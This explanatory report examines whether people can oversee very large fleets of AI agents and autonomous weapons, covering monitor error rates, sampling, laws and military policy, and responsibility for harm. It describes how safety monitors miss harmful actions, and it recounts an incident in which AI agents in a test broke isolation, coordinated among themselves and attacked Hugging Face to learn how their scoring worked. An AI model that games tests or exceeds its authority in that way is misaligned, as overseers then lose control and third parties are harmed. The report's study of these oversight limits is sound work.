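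Because one correction reaches every copy, a small sample can improve a very large fleet. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose giving each fleet an "error budget", an idea from the engineers who keep large websites running. The machines may do more on their own while their errors stay within the budget, and must refer more decisions to people as they use it up. A strict budget would be slow to enforce. If it allowed 100 errors a day, a sample of 3,000 would contain 0.3 errors on average when the fleet was at the limit and 0.6 when it was at twice the limit, so reviewers might need weeks to tell the difference.

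Sampling cannot prevent a particular harm. Any one decision has a 0.3% chance of being among the 3,000 reviewed, and the review usually comes after the act. For agents whose actions are irreversible, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends intervening while the agent is working, such as by asking a person to confirm each high-impact step. The agent could meanwhile continue work that does not depend on the answer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that traditional safeguards, namely emergency kill switches and rollbacks, might not be effective with AI agents.

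The number of people needed for such confirmations depends on how many actions are irreversible. If one in 1,000 of the fleet's decisions were irreversible, and the software could recognise them, people would have to approve 1,000 a day, which is about 17 hours' work. The share of irreversible decisions could be far higher in a fleet of armed drones.

### Monitors that select cases

A monitor is a program that examines every decision and flags those that look wrong. Suppose it catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of sound decisions. On a day with 100 errors, the number of flags is:

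0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094

At a minute each, these take 21 reviewers instead of 2,083, and the monitor misses five errors.

Fewer than 1% of the flags are real errors, because sound decisions outnumber wrong ones by about 10,000 to one. Each reviewer would check 480 flags in a shift, and only four or five would be real errors. People tend to stop looking closely when errors are this rare. If the reviewers caught only half of the 95 flagged errors, about 52 errors a day would get through, and a reviewer would have approved nearly all of them.

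Improving the monitor's catch rate from 95% to 99% would then stop only two more errors a day. Cutting false flags would probably help more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of sound decisions, the 21 reviewers would have about 1,100 flags a day and could spend nine minutes on each.

A good monitor's misses are hard to measure. The five missed errors would be among almost 990,000 unflagged decisions, so reviewers would need a random sample of about 590,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. At 3,000 cases a day, that would take more than six months. An organisation can instead plant known errors and count how many the monitor catches, but this covers only the kinds of error someone has thought of.

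### How accurate are real monitors?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the monitor that replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code. A fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, examines each action that could do real damage. It wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower check reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. Together, the two stages wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones.

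Applied to the invented fleet, these rates show how much the balance between false flags and misses matters:

| Monitor | Flags per day | Reviewers needed | Flags that are real errors | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented monitor | 10,094 | 21 | 0.9% | 5 |
| Fast filter alone | 85,085 | 177 | 0.1% | 7 |
| Filter and slower check | 4,083 | 9 | 2% | 17 |

The rates come from programming, so they would not carry over to drones or cars. Claude Code also alerts a person to flagged actions only after blocking three in a row or 20 in a session. Until then, it blocks each one and the agent tries another way.

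The 17% is based on 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. This weakness could matter well beyond programming, because moral decisions often depend on what someone has authorised as well as on what could go wrong.

Results vary widely between tests. In the experiment where paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands, and according to Anthropic it did no worse in long sessions. But besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the monitor missed 81% of 142 actions that went beyond the agent's authority. This second-hand account deserves less weight, but anyone choosing a monitor would want to know which errors it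 was tested on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Making a monitor more suspicious can cause more false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an AI code reviewer that was given an extra instruction to look for whatever the existing tests did not cover. Over eight readings of each piece of code, the instruction raised the share of defects caught from 30% to 61%, but it also raised the share of correct code blocked from 16% to 37%.

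OpenAI has reported a much lighter load for its human reviewers. Over five months, its monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day, according to IT Brief Australia. Many came from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't account for problems that both the monitor and the employees missed. The monitor checked sessions only after the actions had taken place, so it could not stop them.

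### Shared blind spots

A second monitor could catch errors the first misses. If each misses 5% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both would miss only one error in 400, which for this fleet is one every four days. False flags would nearly double, and the organisation would need about 42 reviewers. But if both monitors miss the same errors, the organisation would pay for the extra reviewers and still miss five errors a day.

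Telukunta and colleagues therefore recommend using different base models where a failure would do the most damage. Asking one model several times is a poor substitute. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found that when AI had written a faulty software test, generating more tests independently did not reliably expose the fault.

People and monitors can also overlook the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have rejected about 16 of the 116. Perhaps those commands looked less dangerous to everyone. Either way, adding a person after a monitor may protect less than expected from their separate success rates.

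### Does Ashby's law prove that oversight must fail?

Some recent papers argue that people cannot oversee large numbers of agents as a matter of principle. They rely on the law of requisite variety, which comes from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The law says that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives a formal version:

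remaining variety ≥ variety of the environment − variety of the regulator

Variety here is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states. Suppose a search robot can get into eight kinds of trouble, each needing a different response, and the soldier can only tell it to stop or continue. The troubles have three bits of variety (2³ = 8) and the soldier's commands have one. At least two bits remain, so the troubles will lead to at least four different outcomes, although the soldier wanted only one.

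Telukunta and colleagues conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They reason that the range of things agents can do grows rapidly with the number of agents and tools, while a person's capacity stays the same. This is plausible, but their mathematics does not establish it. They say that adequate oversight must satisfy:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

H(A) is the uncertainty about what the agents will do, H(O) is the variety of the overseer's behaviour, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once the overseer's behaviour is known. The right-hand side is therefore the information the two share. This can never exceed H(O), so every overseer meets the condition, including one who ignores the agents completely.

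Their practical version multiplies human variety by a "gain" from tools such as triage and summaries, and requires the result to at least equal the agents' variety. The test is informative, because an organisation could fail it, but only once somebody decides how to measure variety and gain. Counting cases would not be enough. By that measure, the invented monitor has a gain of about 99 because it reduces a million cases to 10,094, but a monitor that flagged one case a day would have a gain of a million and be almost useless.

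The law also concerns variety, whereas the fleet's reviewers have a problem with volume. If 100,000 copies keep meeting the same two situations, two rules may be enough for all of them. More copies add variety when they meet new situations or affect one another. The law therefore supports distinguishing copies from contexts, but an organisation cannot use it to calculate how many reviewers to hire.

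Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, makes a weaker claim for the law of requisite variety. He uses it to argue that a one-off audit cannot by itself control agents that keep choosing new courses of action, and calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat requisite variety as one of four conditions for control. The other three are that people can set and change goals, have a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, and can keep the goals of a system's parts in line with their own. On their account, an overseer who knows the right response but lacks the time or reach to deliver it does not have enough variety. Designers could use the four conditions as a checklist, but they restate the problem of large numbers and do not prove that it is unsolvable.

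### When agents act together

Individually permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one, as with the invoice data sent to an auditor, and different agents may take those actions. In an example from Janssen, one agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a business deal and another is allowed to message a trading desk, but it may be a breach if information from the documents reaches the traders. To tell whether this happened, a reviewer needs records of what kind of information the first agent read and where the content of the second agent's message came from.

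A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

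Together, the agents did things they probably could not have done alone. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. When METR picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. A reviewer who saw only one of these runs might have taken it for an ordinary failure. To reconstruct the events, the investigators had to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

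METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the report does not show that separate checks on each agent failed. Many individual actions were clearly out of bounds, and METR thinks OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, which the company had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. Checking agents one at a time might therefore have stopped much of the harm without revealing that hundreds of them were working on the same plan. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, partly over this incident, alleging inadequate safeguards and monitoring.

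Random sampling could also have given a warning. If 30,000 agents were running, a sample of about 130 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 700 attackers, and a reviewer would only have had to notice that this agent was receiving messages from other agents. Finding those messages could still have taken a long time, because the agents' records often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, one person working full-time would need more than 30 years to read the roughly 1,300 records that METR obtained.

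The investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often uncritically repeated the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an analysis agent did not mention that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the analysis agents lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

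## What do laws and military policies require, and do they take numbers into account?

Most laws and military policies require that people be able to oversee a system, but let the organisation that uses it decide how many people that takes. Few deal with large numbers directly by limiting how many machines one person may oversee or how many decisions one person may approve in an hour. China set such a limit for robotaxis when it required about one remote operator for every three cars.

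### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, an American group that follows weapons policy, points out that neither the 2012 original nor the 2023 version explains which levels are appropriate.

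The vagueness seems deliberate. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. The rule also requires somebody to use judgement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but it doesn't require anybody to control the weapon by steering it or approving each shot.

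The directive requires tests to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within the period and area its commander intends. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. A drone without a radio link, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, could only break off. The commander chooses the period and area, and the directive sets no maximum for either, or for the number of weapons one person may launch or supervise.

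A weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The review, like refinement, therefore depends on types and contexts rather than the number of weapons. An army could win approval for a weapon it expects to use by the dozen and then buy thousands without a new review, unless the larger number also changed one of the listed features, for instance because the weapons now coordinated through new software.

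Even so, the officials could become a bottleneck. In the larger version of the invented programme, with 40 types in 20 contexts, reviewing every combination separately at both stages would take 1,600 rounds of approval, or more than six every working day if they all fell in one year. One application could cover several contexts, but the officials would then have less reason to look closely at any of them.

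Many weapons need no senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, are exempt, and this would cover most drones with last-mile autonomy. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are also exempt, provided that an operator supervises them and they attack objects rather than people. A saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than the defence can easily handle, so the directive does take large numbers into account, but as a reason for less review. That is defensible for interceptors, because delay can kill people, but an operator who watches dozens of interceptions in a minute will have little chance to stop a wrong one. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the senior review in case of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service, which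 advises American lawmakers.

The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, cyber operations or systems that are not weapons, which leaves out software that only proposes targets. A program that suggests thousands of lorries as targets may therefore need no signatures under this policy, as long as a person selects each one, even though a drone that selects a single lorry itself may need six. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring such programs under the directive and move the review closer to where the largest numbers of decisions arise.

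Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials apply any of this. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it uses the directive or which weapons have gone through the process. Congress requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, as well as notice of any waiver.

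### What changed in Washington in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The requirements described above come from the 2023 text, and a revision could tighten or loosen them.

The memorandum favours speed and requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and keeps commanders accountable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". An analyst facing 10,000 alerts formally has that ability, because they could open and act on any single alert. The definition would be far more demanding if it set a time limit for corrective action.

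Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) of Arizona, a Marine veteran, objected to the timetable in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in host countries. A host country might then withdraw the use of its bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick badly tested weapons into causing an incident. He also asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm, DefenseScoop reports. His questions concern the quality of the weapons and the review more than the number of people overseeing them. But a larger fleet would make his scenario worse, because a fault that an enemy can trigger in one weapon is usually present in every copy.

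NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine contrasts current practice, in which a person starts each action, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the relevant chapter of the doctrine is about the future.

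A person who spends 30 seconds on each target before starting an attack can start at most 120 attacks an hour. If the person's role changes from starting attacks to monitoring them, there is no comparable limit on how many they can be said to monitor.

The Pentagon is also preparing to buy and organise autonomous systems on a larger scale. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its staff will develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. They will also coordinate with the armed services on manpower, which could give them an opportunity to consider how many supervisors the new systems need.

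### Must people always choose the target in Britain?

British policy has loosened since 2013, when a minister promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The government's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Semafor adds that other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

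As with Ukraine's interceptors, the official's argument is stronger for urgent defence than for planned attacks. Britain would not necessarily benefit from giving up human control just because an enemy doesn't care about it, and a government could relax the rule for shooting down drones while keeping it for attacks near people.

A requirement that people choose every target also limits the number of attacks, even if it sets no numerical cap. To attack twice as many targets, an army needs more people or has to give each target less thought. The second option weakens the limit, because a person who approves a target in seconds still complies on paper. Lifting the requirement would remove even this loose connection between the number of attacks and the number of people who decide on them.

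### The limits that the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, comes closer than any government text discussed here to making numbers a legal matter. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to apply force against people. For all others, its 2021 position calls for limits on:

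- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
- the duration, geographical scope and scale of use;
- the situations of use, for example only where no civilians are present.

It also calls for effective human supervision, with the possibility of timely intervention and deactivation.

The ICRC's limits on duration, area and scale are meant to let people exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. This purpose addresses a gap that Roff and Moyes found in their own rule, which is that the law does not specify how large or long a single "attack" may be. A commander who sends six drones to one fuel depot for ten minutes can roughly predict what will happen, but one who sends 1,000 drones across a province for a day cannot, even if every drone is of the same well-tested type.

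The position gives no figures, however, so states could agree to limit scale and then disagree about whether 50 drones or 5,000 is too many. The ban on unpredictable weapons might also limit scale to some extent, because a large group can behave unpredictably even when each machine in it does not. To apply the ban that way, reviewers would have to assess the group as well as the single weapon.

### The talks at the United Nations

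In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a non-binding resolution calling on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies notes in an analysis on allAfrica that the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The CCW, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, works by consensus, so any of the five opponents that is a member could block the negotiations.

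The convention's review conference in Geneva ended in the early hours of 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", and at about two in the morning it proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

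Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both countries in his headline, although most of the final objections he recounts came from Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, was more positive, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", according to Anews, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding one concluded by the end of 2026.

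Deleting "restrictions" matters for large deployments because limits on duration, area and scale are restrictions, although the experts can still propose such limits. In 2023 their predecessors agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon engages and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Drafts discussed in 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American preference for judgement with the control that many other states demand. Like "appropriate levels", the phrase leaves open how much judgement and control is required. In September 2026 the expert group adopted a report that Løvold calls heavily watered down.

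Opponents of new rules argue that the existing law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, a position the United States and Russia have long held. One draft during the Geneva talks reflected this view, saying the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" that law and add new rules only "where necessary". American officials also expect AI to make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and they worry about rivals who use autonomous weapons with little human oversight.

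Supporters of a ban accept that existing law applies. Hassen argues that following it requires people to assess the expected civilian harm and recognise when a fighter surrenders, which takes judgement about the particular situation. She also cites cluster munitions as a warning, since they were made abroad and did lasting harm to civilians in Africa. The UN Human Rights Office counted more than 1,630 civilians killed by drones in Sudan between January and October 2026, though Hassen acknowledges that these deaths are not evidence that any drone chose its own target. The moral case for a ban goes beyond these practical reasons.

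Supporters of a treaty have the stronger argument about how existing law deals with numbers. The law requires care in each attack, but a commander can't work out from it how many simultaneous attacks one person may direct. The opponents' worry about rivals is harder to answer. A drone that chooses its own target can look the same as one that doesn't, so states would struggle to check compliance with a ban or with any limit on how many drones one operator may send. A treaty could still influence what law-abiding armies buy and what manufacturers are willing to sell.

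### Europe's rules for civilian AI

The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

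- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this sets a maximum number of decisions per person, but a regulator could still read one into the word "effectively". An employee who has to check 5,000 rejected job applications in an eight-hour shift has under six seconds for each, and the employer would have difficulty defending this as effective oversight or adequate support. A flexible standard can therefore limit numbers when an outside authority enforces it, but the Pentagon largely judges its own compliance with "appropriate levels". Under a flexible standard,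 a company also may not learn the limit until after it has built the system, when people may already have been harmed. Reviewers can also meet the requirement on paper while approving nearly everything.

Article 14 does set one number, for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of matches. If each person needs a minute per match, 1,000 matches a day take about 33 hours of work, or four to five people's shifts, and 10,000 take ten times as many.

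The rule sets no minimum time for a check, so two hurried people could satisfy it in a few seconds. They may also make the same mistake if the two faces look alike. EU or national law can drop the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cars and civil aircraft, including drones, fall mainly under their own safety rules, so Article 14 does not directly govern a robotaxi company's remote staff. In the United States, Senator Markey's staff found no federal standard for that work.

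### How many drones may one person fly?

American aviation law sets the plainest limit. Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for drones under 55 pounds, bars anyone from piloting or acting as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. This is well below the eight to twelve that one operator managed in experiments.

The agency can waive the limit if an applicant shows that the flight will be safe. Waivers allow one pilot to run a light show with hundreds of drones, which follow programmed paths over a closed area and make no decisions about the people below. The burden of proof is therefore on the operator who wants to fly more drones, whereas the military directive doesn't require a commander to prove anything before launching more copies of an approved weapon.

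The agency proposed a different approach for larger operations in August 2025. Its draft rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, assume that drones mostly fly themselves while a flight coordinator stands by to step in. Companies with the simpler type of authorisation could have up to 100 active drones for deliveries and 25 for aerial surveys. These caps apply to each company's fleet, not to each coordinator. They limit the damage that one company's faulty software could do, but a company with 100 active delivery drones would meet the cap whether it employed one coordinator or ten.

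Aviation rules also mainly address collisions and crashes, so a pilot with one drone can obey Part 107 and still film a family through a window.

### Could a law set a sensible number?

A fixed cap on machines per person is easy to check, but the right figure depends on the task. A limit of ten would be far too strict for a drone light show and too loose for search robots that need a person to make a moral decision every minute. Swarms are also hard to count, because an owner could describe 200 drones as one system.

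Lawmakers could instead regulate how quickly a person has to respond. Suppose a law required that 95% of requests reach a person within a minute. In the simple queue described earlier, where each machine asks for help every ten minutes and each request takes 30 seconds, one person could supervise at most four machines. If each machine needed help only once an hour, one person could supervise many more, so the limit would adjust to the technology without a new law. Companies could comply by hiring people, sharing queues or making machines that need less help.

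Speed is only part of good oversight, and a company could meet the response-time target by rushing each decision or designing machines that seldom refer decisions to a person. A regulator would also have to plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch. That is intrusive but workable for a taxi fleet or a hiring program. In a war, jamming would disrupt response times and no outside inspector would be there to measure them, so limits on duration, area and scale that commanders can apply before launch seem more realistic.

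| Instrument | Legal force | What it demands of overseers | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Internal policy that the Pentagon can revise | Appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force | None |
| British policy on military AI (2022) | Government policy, under debate in 2026 | Context-appropriate human involvement | None |
| ICRC position (2021) | None; a proposal to states | Judgement and control over a specific attack, with timely intervention | Limits on duration, area and scale, without figures |
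| First Committee resolution (2026) | Not binding | Human responsibility, through rules still to be negotiated | None |
| CCW instrument | Undecided; experts have two years | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Understanding, monitoring and the ability to override or stop | At least two people per remote biometric match, with exceptions |
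| US Part 107 | Binding | Direct responsibility for the flight | One drone per person, unless waived |
| US Part 108 (2025 draft) | Proposed rule | A flight coordinator who can step in | Fleet caps such as 100 delivery drones per company, for the simpler authorisation |

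## Is it ethical to deploy systems whose individual decisions nobody can review?

An organisation could obey every rule described so far and still run a fleet whose decisions mostly go unexamined. Written out in full, the worry about such fleets is an argument with three premises:

1. It is ethical to deploy autonomous systems only if people have meaningful control over them.
2. People have meaningful control only if operators and affected people have refined how each system makes decisions.
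3. When systems number in the thousands or millions, people cannot do this for each one.

Therefore, it is unethical to deploy autonomous systems in such numbers.

The conclusion follows only if "each system" means the same thing in the second and third premises. If it means each copy, the third premise is true but the second is implausible, because repeating a workshop for an identical robot teaches participants nothing new. If it means each type, the second premise is more plausible, but the third holds only for organisations with many types, contexts and updates, as the invented fleet showed. The argument is therefore stronger against a programme with 40 types and weekly updates than against a million copies of one well-examined drone.

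Another version replaces refinement with review, so that control requires that people can review each decision. People could not review all of the million decisions the invented fleet makes each day, but if the machines keep good records, they could review any one of them, for example after a complaint. An unchecked decision is easier to defend if someone can reconstruct it later, because the person it harmed can still get an answer.

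People who disagree about large deployments usually reject different parts of the argument:

| Position | Is control necessary? | Does control require refining each system? | Is that impossible in large numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit or restrict | Yes | They ask for something stricter in war, which is control over each attack | Yes, if one weapon makes many attacks |
| Rely on design and command | Yes | No, because limits and instructions can be enough | They need not decide |
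| Judge by outcomes | Not always | They need not decide | They need not decide |
| Keep up with rivals | Only if rivals hold back too | They need not decide | Often yes, which is why they find control too costly |

### Who answers for the harm?

One reason to insist on human control is that somebody should answer for the harm a machine does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004 (Simpson and Müller, 2016, *Just War and Robots’ Killings*). He was concerned with machines that adapt to their surroundings, so nobody can fully predict what they will do.

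The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to war in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers three candidates who might be tried for the war crime and rejects them all.

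Blaming the programmers when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and the machine has since learned from experience in ways they could not foresee. The commander seems a better candidate for blame, because armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. But Sparrow argues that blaming the officer becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses its own targets, which is what the army bought it to do. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, and if it could suffer as people do, sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

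Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the victims, because nobody answers for their deaths, or to an officer held responsible for something they could not control. He argues that the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that relatives are entitled to know who made the decision and why.

He allows for accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. "Typically" is hard to apply when weapons are used in large numbers. If nobody could fairly be held responsible for one strike in 10,000, such strikes would be rare, but at Ukraine's rate of about 200,000 successful drone strikes in June, there would be 20 a month. An army that expects 20 such strikes every month can hardly treat each one as an unforeseeable accident.

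Simpson and Müller deny that the gap exists for these machines. Sparrow had compared them to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to answer for them fully. Simpson and Müller reply that responsibility for killings by the child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa clearly lies with its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him arm and lead the children. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous task to a person or machine that is not competent to do it. This is convincing when commanders know that a machine is not ready, but less so when the machine had an excellent record and then failed in a way nobody had seen before.

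Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the machines do. This would be fairer to the officer, who would at least have volunteered. But accepting responsibility for a million decisions a day would mean little unless the officer could stop the fleet and faced a serious penalty for any wrongful harm it caused.

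### Too many people, or the nearest one

People can also escape responsibility for a harm because too many of them contributed to it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts one of her examples, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers, managers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to see which of them was responsible. An organisation can reduce this problem by assigning duties clearly beforehand, but that does not help with a responsibility gap, where nobody could have foreseen the harm whatever their duties were.

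Ordinary bombing already involves many people. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, describes a pilot who attacks a military compound. Other people have chosen the target, estimated the risk to civilians and selected the bombs. The pilot flies within range, a computer suggests when to release the bombs, and satellite navigation guides them down. Clouds hide the target, so the pilot can't check any of this. Umbrello concludes that the military organisation has control, not the pilot. This is a good argument that having a person release the weapon doesn't guarantee control, though the organisation still needs particular people who will answer for each part of the process.

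The opposite mistake is to put all the blame on the person closest to the accident. Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the machine's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Yet the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down.

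Elish accepts that operators in such cases can be at fault. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed control back to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. But the stall warning was also misleading. At extreme angles the aircraft's computer rejected the readings and stopped the warning, which sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus was already replacing that kind of sensor but had not reached this aircraft. All 228 people on board died, and American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish adds that automation has made flying much safer overall, and her complaint is about who gets the blame.

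An organisation with a large fleet can easily create a crumple zone by appointing someone to supervise more machines than one person can handle. In the earlier example of one person with 18 machines, about three-quarters of requests waited for more than a minute. If a casualty died during such a wait, the records would still show that a trained person had been in charge. Appointing a supervisor can therefore seem to close the responsibility gap while only giving the organisation someone to blame.

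### How a swarm's design moves responsibility

Large numbers do not spread responsibility by themselves. When Ukraine sent roughly 100 small drones against Russian airbases on 1 June 2025, each reportedly had its own pilot, so there was a person to ask about each attack. That changes when drones decide together. Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), argues that responsibility depends on how a swarm combines its members' readings into one action. He describes three patterns:

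- A small group attacks only when every drone's own conditions for attacking are met.
- A large group succeeds if enough of its members reach their targets, and its planners expect to lose many of them.
- One drone leads and the others follow.

A calculation shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose five drones examine a lorry. Each one mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one 10% of the time and recognises a real military lorry 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. (The middle row applies the idea of "enough members" to recognising a target, whereas Oktenli applies it to reaching one.)

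| Rule | Chance of attacking a civilian lorry | Chance of attacking a military lorry |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |
| At least three must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| The leader decides | 10% | 90% |

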